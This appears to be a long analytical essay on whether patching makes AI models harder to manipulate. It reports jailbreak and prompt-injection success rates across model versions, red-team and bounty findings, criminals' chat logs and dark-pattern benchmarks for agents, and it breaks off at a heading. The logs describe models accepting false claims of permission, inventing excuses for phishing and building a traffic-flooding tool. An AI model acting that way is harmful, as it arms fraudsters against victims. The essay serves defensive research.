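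This is evidence against the idea that models will become hard to manipulate just by getting smarter. It doesn't refute OpenAI's forecast about a maximally intelligent model, because the exam tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, which may have little to do with noticing a deception. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that its filter can't. Ball and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme version of this mismatch, in which a weak filter screens messages for a stronger model.

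Open models, which anyone can download, have improved much less because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't patch their copies. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### Hacking requests in 2026

Companies have since put more effort into blocking requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in April, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for such requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

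Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies reported for subjects outside biology, so strong protection may have spread to a second subject. But the models and requests were different, and the testers had at least a few more months' experience. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the attack, but AISI couldn't verify the repair because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says its final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That was a static test, because those testers had designed their attacks against earlier versions.

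Hours of expert time are also becoming a less reliable measure. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, describes AISI's red team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it complied. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an expert might spend ten minutes starting a search that runs all night. The number of messages and the cost of sending them would be better measures for comparing versions.

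The provider may notice thousands of forbidden requests coming from one account. OpenAI's system, for example, escalates suspicious accounts for review and can restrict or ban them. AISI has permission to continue, but a criminal may lose the account and have to open another. An attack that is cheap in a test could therefore be expensive for a criminal who pays for their own accounts.

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. Both models faced the same tests, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but OpenAI chose the tests, trained the model and graded the results. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at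 least once 59% of the time, unless a filter or an account ban stopped them first.

Long conversations can have a similar effect. VentureBeat cites a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over multiple turns.

### How the filters work

GPT-5.5 uses two filters in sequence for hacking requests. A fast classifier flags messages and answers that concern cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model identifies the kind of activity involved and blocks high-risk answers. This saves money because the slower model checks only what the classifier flags. If the slower model costs 100 times as much per message as the classifier, and 2% of messages concern cybersecurity, the average cost per message is 3 times that of the classifier, compared with 100 times for sending everything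 to the slower model. However, a message never reaches the slower model if the classifier wrongly treats it as unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, also block many requests that are probably innocent, which makes harmful requests harder to disguise. If a classifier scores requests from 0 for plainly harmless to 100 for plainly harmful and blocks anything above 50, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score from 80 to 40 gets it through. The same request would be blocked if the threshold were 20. Anthropic calls the extra range a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

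A filter with a wide margin mostly inconveniences innocent users, because attackers are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the margin blocks 1% of the innocent ones, the filter stops about 1,000 innocent requests for every harmful one it could catch. Narrowing the margin would please nearly all users, but it would also help attackers.

Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model. During outside testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the filters' settings, and later settings held up better against jailbreaks that testers had already used. Some weaknesses require larger changes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters, known as Constitutional Classifiers, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to automate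 the attacks. Anthropic responded with targeted improvements and changed the filters' architecture.

These were successive rounds of attack and repair on a real product, much like those Tseng and colleagues ran on a Go program. AISI says the work with Anthropic and a similar exercise with OpenAI uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Without a record of how much work each one took to find, we can't tell from this count whether vulnerabilities are running out.

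### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a filter began with a dispute over whether the filter had seriously failed. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

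Anthropic considers the failure minor. Its statement on the day of the suspension, reproduced by software developer Simon Willison (2026), described a potential jailbreak that was "narrow" and "non-universal". Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But it still got past a filter that was supposed to block such requests as part of the safety margin.

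Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considers both extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure is for a technique the classifier was trained to stop, and only tests with new attacks would show whether it also blocks similar techniques.

The repair also made the model less useful because the new classifier blocks innocent requests more often during routine programming, The Decoder reported. If each such repair blocked another 0.2% of honest requests, 25 repairs would block another 5%, and the company would be under pressure to loosen the filter. Progress could stall this way even if the developer could repair every reported jailbreak. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes, so they may not accumulate.

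The dispute led Anthropic to propose a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could learn of it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first. That seems reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but a test of manipulability should give this criterion less weight. If a clerk believes that two documents are secret, it is equally easy to talk her into giving away either one, even if one of them is actually public.

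Developers also invite the public to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies, and OpenAI has run a bug bounty for biological misuse of GPT-5.5. Schechter wanted a market price for software flaws, and bounties could provide one for jailbreaks. If nobody claimed $10,000 for a universal jailbreak but several people claimed $50,000, finding one would probably cost between those amounts. However, a prize may go unclaimed because few people tried, or because someone found a jailbreak and chose not to report it.

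### Prompt injection from version to version

The published trend for agents is also downwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injection success rates had fallen over time. Few companies publish enough data to check this. VentureBeat compared companies' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, some with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models.

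OpenAI has scored several versions on a test of connectors, which let a model read a user's email, files and other accounts. The score measures how often the model resists a set of known attacks. The scores imply that attacks succeeded 35.1% of the time against GPT-5.1, 2.9% against GPT-5.2, 0.2% against GPT-5.4 and 3.7% against GPT-5.5. The success rate fell nearly to zero over the first three of these versions, then rose with GPT-5.5, though it stayed far below the rate for GPT-5.1.

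OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, but if GPT-5.4 failed at least once, there must have been about 400 or more, because one failure among fewer would have produced a lower score. GPT-5.5 would then have failed about 15 times for each GPT-5.4 failure, which is unlikely to be chance if the trials were independent. Perhaps GPT-5.5 lost some of GPT-5.4's resistance during training. OpenAI also notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, so patches made after GPT-5.4's release may have raised its score.

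In simulated long conversations, most of the improvement again came in a single step. Programs playing adversarial users tried to get the models to break OpenAI's rules on mental health. The share of acceptable replies was 75.3% for GPT-5.1 and 97.5%, 98.5% and 98.1% for the later versions.

OpenAI's browser agent would be a more useful case, because the company repeatedly retrains it against its own automated attacker. But the GPT-5.5 document contains no score for browser attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether each round of retraining makes the next attack harder to find.

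Anthropic has published a clearer comparison of browser agents. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against four models, first without extra safeguards, then with two generations of safeguards. Anthropic reports the rates as shares of all attempts.

| Model | No added safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
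| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4 with its successor did not change the attack success rate, while the improved safeguards cut it by about 80% or more for every model. This supports Davies's view that targeted investment matters more than general progress. But even the low final rates could leave many environments vulnerable to repeated attempts. At the 1.4% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments if the successes were spread evenly, though most environments would resist every attempt if the successes were concentrated in a few.

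### One attempt and many

Other tests report both kinds of rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks, on which some competing models did much worse than Opus 4.5, with rates of up to 92%. For later models, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports results from a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. SuperAlign, a secondary source, quotes Anthropic's figures for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

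| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Newer joint benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Newer joint benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Computer use, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 57.1% after 200 |

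Only the two results from the newer benchmark allow a direct comparison between versions. After 15 attempts, a little over a third as many attacks had succeeded against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The large drop from Opus 4.5's figures can't be counted as progress, because the attacks and the number of attempts both changed. Success rates can differ between tests even for the same model. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark but 0.5% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

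Repeated attempts also raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.5, from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in 99% of cases. The lower actual figure means that some targets were much harder than others, as Feng and colleagues' formula assumes. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of targets that resisted every attempt fell from 66.4% to 37%. If it fell by the same proportion with the next tenfold increase, about 21% would still resist after 1,000 attempts. That is a guess from two points, but it suggests that an attacker would make slow progress against the last targets.

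The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Its creators chose attacks that work widely, but a fixed set can't be adapted to a new model. Anthropic also helped build the benchmark, so it knew about the test in advance. According to TechFeed, the benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. OpenAI likewise replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one shortly before GPT-5.4. Replacing easy tests is sensible, but it cuts short the long series of results that would show whether patching keeps working.

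The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the result would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of all situations being vulnerable, and real attackers look for the vulnerable ones. Earlier tests had also found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, so the Opus 5 result needs confirmation from independent attackers with plenty of time.

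Outside testers sometimes find weaknesses that benchmarks of planted text would miss. CAISI combined two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack on the model itself, and could in some conditions take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. The fix may have been quick because the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws.

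### What criminals say to chatbots

Real attackers often don't need the methods that these tests cover. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of logs of criminals' conversations with AI tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers accidentally exposed the logs, which came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

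The Talos researchers found that most of the time, people claimed that they had permission or owned the equipment, and the model helped them. The researchers found no sophisticated disguises. Such claims are hard to judge because security professionals honestly make the same requests every day. In response, OpenAI verifies the identity of users who want the most sensitive help with hacking.

One man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first objected that the recipients hadn't signed up for his service and compared the plan to phishing. When he claimed they were his own former users, it dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for files that carried other companies' names. An ordinarily careful employee who had just noticed those names would probably have asked for proof, so this looks like a failure by the human standard as well.

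In another case, a man with little knowledge of programming asked for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, claiming that he wanted to test his own network. The model built a basic version and began to resist only later, as evidence accumulated that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A freelance programmer might have believed his story too, but the man might have escaped the model's growing suspicion by starting a new conversation. Newer safeguards are meant to address this, and OpenAI says that Astra's can take more account of earlier conversations.

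These logs don't provide a success rate. People who leave their files exposed may be less careful than other criminals, and those whose requests the models refused may have given up and left little to find. Talos also covers tools from several companies and doesn't compare old and new versions. The logs show that such lies often still worked on products in use, but not whether patching has made them less effective.

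They also show how attackers get around constraints that a test might assume. Axios reports that some seemed to be using stolen business accounts, so somebody else paid for the attempts and would lose the account if the provider closed it. Another attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to one without safeguards, which completed the task. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable systems still gains time, because criminals have to wait for unguarded models to catch up. In December 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

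## Measurements of people and AI systems facing manipulation

Phishing is a kind of manipulation in which a fraudulent email gets its reader to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many employers have for years measured how easily people fall for it by sending their staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses ten such emails that UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent to nearly 20,000 employees during 2023. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* calls this the largest study of anti-phishing training so far.

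### How often employees click

Each employee received one email a month for eight months. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. The average across all emails was about 13%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the last one.

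Some people click more readily than others. About a quarter clicked at least twice, and one person clicked every time. If everyone had been equally likely to click, nearly two-thirds would have clicked at least once.

Comparing the 13% with the 1.4% of attempts that succeeded against Anthropic's best-protected browser agent does not show that AI systems are already harder to fool than people. The emails were aimed at people and the attacks on the agent at a model, and the two figures measure different things. An employee who clicks a link may still close the page before typing a password, and the hospital had let its test emails past filters that would have stopped some of them. On the other hand, the agent's attacker could adapt to the agent, while the hospital's emails were fixed in advance.

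### Training as a patch for people

The hospital also tested whether training makes people harder to fool. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, employees saw a training page as soon as they clicked, with either advice to read or questions to answer. In the fifth, those who clicked saw only an error message. The click rate per email was 1.7 percentage points lower for trained employees than for untrained ones, whereas the choice of email changed the rate by 29 points.

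Training helped most against one of the least effective emails, a message about a compromised login. About 3.4% of untrained employees clicked on it, compared with about 1.1% of trained ones. With the vacation email, the rate was 31% without training and between 30% and 32% with it. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference either, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

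Other randomised trials have also been discouraging. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain and others followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a smaller study, the same team found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning that future failures would have consequences. Caputo and others found that training had no significant effect over three rounds.

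One reason is that few employees complete the training. At the hospital, employees completed only 24% of sessions, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the type of training, ended as soon as the page opened. Employees who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later than those who had seen one but not finished it. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is only because those who finished were more careful to begin with, since people who finished a page of advice showed no such improvement. Unfinished training isn't a problem with AI models, because the developer controls whether a model's training is completed.

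The training employers usually give therefore seems to have little effect on how well people resist phishing. Their resistance depends much more on what the attacker sends.

### The same people against a stronger persuader

AI systems can now be the attackers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

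| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

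The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its average message was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the shift, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

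The last experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Changing one's mind about a policy or giving to charity isn't normally manipulation, since neither need go against a person's own rules or interests. But a persuader whose false claims work as well as its true ones has much of what a fraudster needs. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This fading matters for elections, but it matters less for fraud, because the victim has to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

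The experiments may also underrate human con artists. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation. A con artist with a prepared script could send long messages as quickly as the AI did. Con artists may also have skills that debaters lack, such as winning trust over several weeks.

The human level therefore varies with who is doing the persuading. Similar people discussing the same issues changed their views almost three times as much when talking to an AI as when talking to an ordinary person. If fraudsters begin to use AI for their conversations, people may fall for more frauds even if they are as careful as before. An AI assistant could then reach the human level without getting any better at resisting fraud, because people were doing worse.

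### Web pages that try to trick their users

To compare people and AI systems directly, researchers have to show both the same tricks. They have mostly done this with dark patterns, which are web page or app designs that steer users into choices against their interests. For example, a shop may add insurance to every order unless the customer unticks a box.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 real websites as the pages loaded. They told 29 participants that the study was a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 believed that the dark patterns belonged to the websites. The participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. Five AI agents, given the same kinds of task, avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

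The researchers found no statistically detectable difference overall between people and agents, but people encountered only about 300 tricks, so the study could easily have missed a difference of about five points. The people were also young, well-educated and used to shopping online. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people fell for dark patterns more often, so a more typical group might have done worse than the agents.

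People and agents mostly failed on the same tricks. Both nearly always resisted pages that tried to shame them or that made the unwanted option more prominent. Both did badly when the page concealed something. People opted out of a preselected extra 44% of the time, and the agents 13% to 37%. When a fee was visible only after clicking a line of text, people clicked it 18% of the time and the agents 8% to 15%. People did better than every agent on these two tricks, but neither difference was statistically significant.

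Other results depended on how the agent reads a page. Two agents saw only a screenshot, like a person, and avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements. The other three also received the page's code, where a faint close button is as easy to find as any other, and avoided at least 93%. When advertisements were disguised as ordinary buttons, the screenshot agents avoided 84% and the others between 45% and 69%. The software that read the code sometimes separated a button from the small "Advertisement" label above it. A developer could presumably fix either weakness without retraining the model.

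By contrast, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that AI agents were more vulnerable than people to dark patterns on websites. The study used 600 generated web tasks, each containing a dark pattern, and 100 tasks from archived copies of real websites. The dark patterns succeeded against 200 people in 31.0% of the generated tasks and 33.4% of the real ones. Against six AI agents, they succeeded in 60% to 79% of the generated tasks and 55% to 71% of the real ones, depending on the agent. The figure of over 70% in the paper's summary therefore doesn't hold for every agent. On copies of the generated pages without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never made the unwanted choice, so the dark patterns were responsible.

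### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because three models appear in both studies. The table shows how often the tricks worked on each. For SusBench, it gives the results with Browser Use, a program that lets a language model operate a browser.

| | SusBench | DECEPTICON, generated pages | DECEPTICON, real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
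| GPT-5 | 31.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

The human figures are nearly the same in both studies, but the models' figures are about twice as high in DECEPTICON. Some difference in the tasks, or in the software connecting the models to the browser, must have made the tricks much more effective against the models but not against people.

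One likely cause of the difference is how much the agent has to decide for itself. SusBench's instructions were meant to be specific enough that the agent wouldn't need to ask anything. Its agents avoided tricks based on popularity, such as a claim about how many people had started a free trial, about 93% of the time. In one DECEPTICON task, the agent had to buy the "best" air fryer, with no criteria for judging which was best. Claims about other customers steered agents in 60% to 94% of cases in DECEPTICON, but people in only 18%. An agent that has to choose the best product may reasonably treat popularity as evidence, but it shouldn't rely on the seller's claims about how popular a product is.

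How the researchers built the generated tasks also worked against the agents. After writing each page, they had an AI agent attempt the task and used the result to make the trick harder. People then removed almost 70% of the tasks, for example because the trick didn't work properly. This process would tend to favour tricks that fool AI agents, much as the altered pictures in vision experiments target the network rather than the human viewer. But this can't fully explain the agents' poor results, because they did nearly as badly on the real pages, which companies had designed for human customers.

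Differences in scoring seem less important. Guo and colleagues left out the 6% to 13% of tasks in which the agent never responded to the trick. Counting all of those as failures would lower GPT-5's avoidance rate from 68% to about 63%, still more than twice its rate in DECEPTICON. The software that connects the model to the browser may matter more. GPT-5 and Gemini used Browser Use in SusBench and a simpler program in DECEPTICON. The most resistant agent in DECEPTICON used Browser Use, but it also ran on a different model, OpenAI's o3, so we can't tell whether the software or the model made the difference.

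None of these agents used a model released after 2025. Newer models may do better, and companies that sell browser agents now train them to resist manipulation. But the disagreement shows that a newer model that scores better on one of these benchmarks might not score better on the other.

### Whether more capable models are easier to steer

DECEPTICON also tests four sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL. The tricks worked about 40% of the time on the smallest and 74% on the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 71% with 16,384. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable.

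Part of this rise may simply be because the larger models got far enough through the websites to encounter more of the tricks, such as the unwanted insurance. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks, and at least 44% of its attempts ended with it neither completing the task nor falling for the trick.

That explanation fits the later part of Gemini's results less well. When the researchers raised its reasoning from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, it completed fewer tasks (27%, down from 38%), but the tricks worked more often (71% of the time, up from 58%). In one example, the model closed an urgent pop-up for a particular air fryer. With little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product, but with more reasoning it later considered whether the pop-up was a clue to a good product and bought the advertised air fryer. For o3, more reasoning made little difference.

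Longer reasoning helped the models that Zaremba and colleagues tested to ignore instructions planted in web pages. A developer can tell a model to ignore them, but no such rule works for product descriptions, which a shopper has to read to choose a product. Extra reasoning may help little, or even do harm, when the difficulty is deciding what to believe.

### Persuasion techniques used on models

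Several dark patterns are ordinary sales techniques, such as claiming that a product is nearly sold out, claiming that everybody else is buying it, or shaming people who decline. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, each on its own purpose-built website. All six resisted the claims of scarcity and popularity, the false deadlines and the shaming.

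The agents' written reasoning suggests that they often avoided manipulation by luck, since they seldom mentioned that a page was manipulative. On a page that used emotional language, for example, GPT-4o avoided the promoted item by choosing the first item with a reasonable price, and its reasoning never mentioned the language. If the seller had put the promoted item first, GPT-4o might well have bought it. An attacker who learned of this habit could exploit it in a way that wouldn't work on people.

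Agents also failed after noticing the problem. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 saw that a consent box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. In DECEPTICON, an agent correctly identified the double negative in a question about sharing personal data as deceptive, then gave the answer that allowed the sharing. Training a model to recognise tricks would not by itself prevent failures like these.

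People failed on many of the same pages for different reasons. They skimmed the text, or accepted having to register because other websites require it too. But they were better at noticing when the outcome was wrong. When a website secretly added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of people corrected it. Four of the six agents did not, including Claude 3.7, which saw the duplicate and went on to the checkout.

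All these techniques used fixed text on a page, so they tell us little about how a model would respond to a persuader who keeps talking, although in the criminals' chat logs that Cisco Talos analysed, a simple lie about having permission often seems to have been enough. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could give a model a rule, let ordinary people, debaters and AI persuaders argue against it, and compare how often the model breaks the rule with how often it does so after an unrelated conversation. Varying the number of factual claims would show whether models, like people, are persuaded more by arguments that contain more of them.

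### Warnings and supervision

Cuvin and colleagues also tested two patches against dark patterns, which worked on people 31.0% of the time and on unpatched GPT-5 agents 70.8% of the time. Describing dark patterns to GPT-5 in advance and telling it to avoid them lowered its rate to 60.3%. Having a second model examine each page and point out suspicious elements lowered it to 39.4%, closing about four-fifths of the gap with people. With the second patch, the rates for the other three models they tested were between 47% and 50%.

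This is some of the most direct evidence that patching can bring an AI system close to the human level, but the test was static, since nobody redesigned the tricks to get past the second model. The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because nobody warned the people or pointed out the tricks to them.

A person can also supervise the agent. Tang and colleagues recruited 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing another eight. While watching, they could let a recording continue or skip the rest, which counted as rejecting the agent's actions. Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided the tricks 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising.

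The researchers report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by the rates they list, it helped in ten, made no difference in four where everybody already avoided the trick, and led to worse results in two. Only about ten people met each trick in each condition, so many of these differences could be chance. The largest difference was for boxes ticked in advance, which people avoided 33% of the time alone and 80% when supervising.

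Supervision worked as well as it did partly because Operator, the most cautious of the six agents, stopped to ask for confirmation on five of the tasks. It may work less well with an agent that rarely asks. The human supervisors often did well by abandoning a task when something looked odd, which in real life would leave the shopping undone. They also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had selected, not the alternatives.

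### Tricks designed for people

Companies developed dark patterns by learning what works on human customers, so a test made up of them covers human weaknesses thoroughly but leaves out most weaknesses that only models have. It contains no text that software can read but people can't see, and no strings of characters found by automated search. People would presumably resist nearly all of those attacks, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat most of the defences they were tested against. An agent that resists dark patterns as well as people do may therefore still be far easier to manipulate overall.

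Tseng and colleagues' definition of human-robustness counts only failures that people would consistently have avoided, which changes how these results should be interpreted. In SusBench, fewer than half of people opted out of preselected extras, so an agent that accepts them hasn't necessarily fallen short. In DECEPTICON, people resisted claims of popularity 82% of the time, so the agents' failures on those pages count against them if "consistently" means at least 80% of the time, but not if it means at least 90%. These figures are averages over many pages, though, and there may be individual pages where nearly everyone resisted and the agents didn't.

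Getting past this limitation requires attackers who are free to choose the best trick for each target.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of the studies above tests people and AI systems on the same job against attackers with the same resources. Paying invoices would suit such a test because the harm is easy to measure in money. Researchers could hire clerks to work for a simulated company, give them ordinary fraud training, and let them phone suppliers or ask a colleague. The AI agents would have the filters and approval steps that a real company would use, and some way to check with suppliers.

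Attackers should have the same budget rather than the same number of attempts. With $1,000 each to cover working time, accounts and any AI tools, an attacker assigned to the clerks might spend it on a few long conversations, while one assigned to the agents might pay for thousands of automated messages. Equal budgets account for retries being cheap against a model and expensive against a person, so the researchers don't have to decide how many retries are fair. If anyone can download the agent's underlying model, attackers should be able to practise on their own copy at their own expense. Attackers should also keep a share of whatever they steal, so that they look for the most profitable fraud rather than the easiest.

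Researchers should assign attackers to clerks or agents at random, so that differences in skill even out. If attacks truly succeeded 10% of the time against one group and 5% against the other, the study would need about 430 attackers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1,000 per attacker, that would cost about $860,000, excluding the clerks' pay. A smaller study could detect a larger difference, such as the one in DECEPTICON.

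The fraudulent invoices should be rare and mixed with honest ones, some of which should look odd, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing to pay anybody. The researchers would count the fraudulent invoices each side paid and the honest ones it rejected or delayed.

They would also have to count losses, because success rates alone can be misleading. If 100 attackers target each side, the clerks might fall for ten frauds and lose $2,000 each time, while the agents fall for four and lose $10,000 each time. The agents would be fooled less often but lose $40,000, twice as much as the clerks. This could easily happen if clerks become more careful as the amount grows and agents don't.

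Once an attack works, the researchers could try it on other clerks and other copies of the agent. This would show how much a criminal could earn by reusing or selling the attack, and whether the agents' losses are likely to happen all at once.

One round would show only how the agent and the clerks compare at the time. To find out what patching achieves, the organisers would have to train the clerks on the frauds that had worked, let the developer patch the agent, and bring in new attackers with the same budget. Some of these attackers should face the unpatched agent and clerks without the new training, to check whether attackers have improved. After several rounds, the amount stolen per dollar the attackers spent would show whether the agent's resistance to fraud was getting closer to the clerks', and whether the clerks' losses were rising as the attackers' AI tools got better.

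## Protections outside the model

An accounts clerk can believe a fraudster's email without costing her employer anything. The company may let her pay out at most $5,000 on her own signature, require a colleague to sign for larger payments, and have her call the supplier on a number already on file before she changes any bank details. These measures don't make the clerk harder to fool. Similar measures around an AI model might keep the whole system from losing more to manipulators than people do, even if the model is more gullible than they are.

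### How companies protect gullible staff

A second signature helps only if the two signers make different mistakes. Suppose the clerk and her colleague each approve 10% of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the frauds get both signatures. If the colleague signs whatever the clerk has signed, 10% get both. Two copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they would be closer to the second case.

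A call-back replaces information from a stranger with information the company already trusts. A short program can automate this by comparing the account number on an invoice with the supplier's record and blocking the payment if they differ, however convincing the email was.

Logs let a company discover a fraud and perhaps recover the money. But an agent can do in minutes what takes a clerk a week, so reading the log at the end of the month may be too late. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, whose talk Poireault reported, wants monitoring that can keep up with the agents and stop them. Liability is harder to carry over from clerks to agents. A clerk may follow the procedure because she could lose her job, but a model doesn't have that incentive, so liability can influence only the companies that build or deploy it.

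Employers also limit what staff can do, though they leave much to judgement. A clerk's login may let her download the whole customer list, but she knows she shouldn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. An agent that borrows the clerk's login therefore needs narrower permissions than she has. hiblick compares such permissions to a valet key, which starts a car but won't open the boot. Security experts told hiblick that rebuilding existing computer systems on this principle was nearly impossible, because almost every layer would have to change.

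### Why prompt injection has no clean fix

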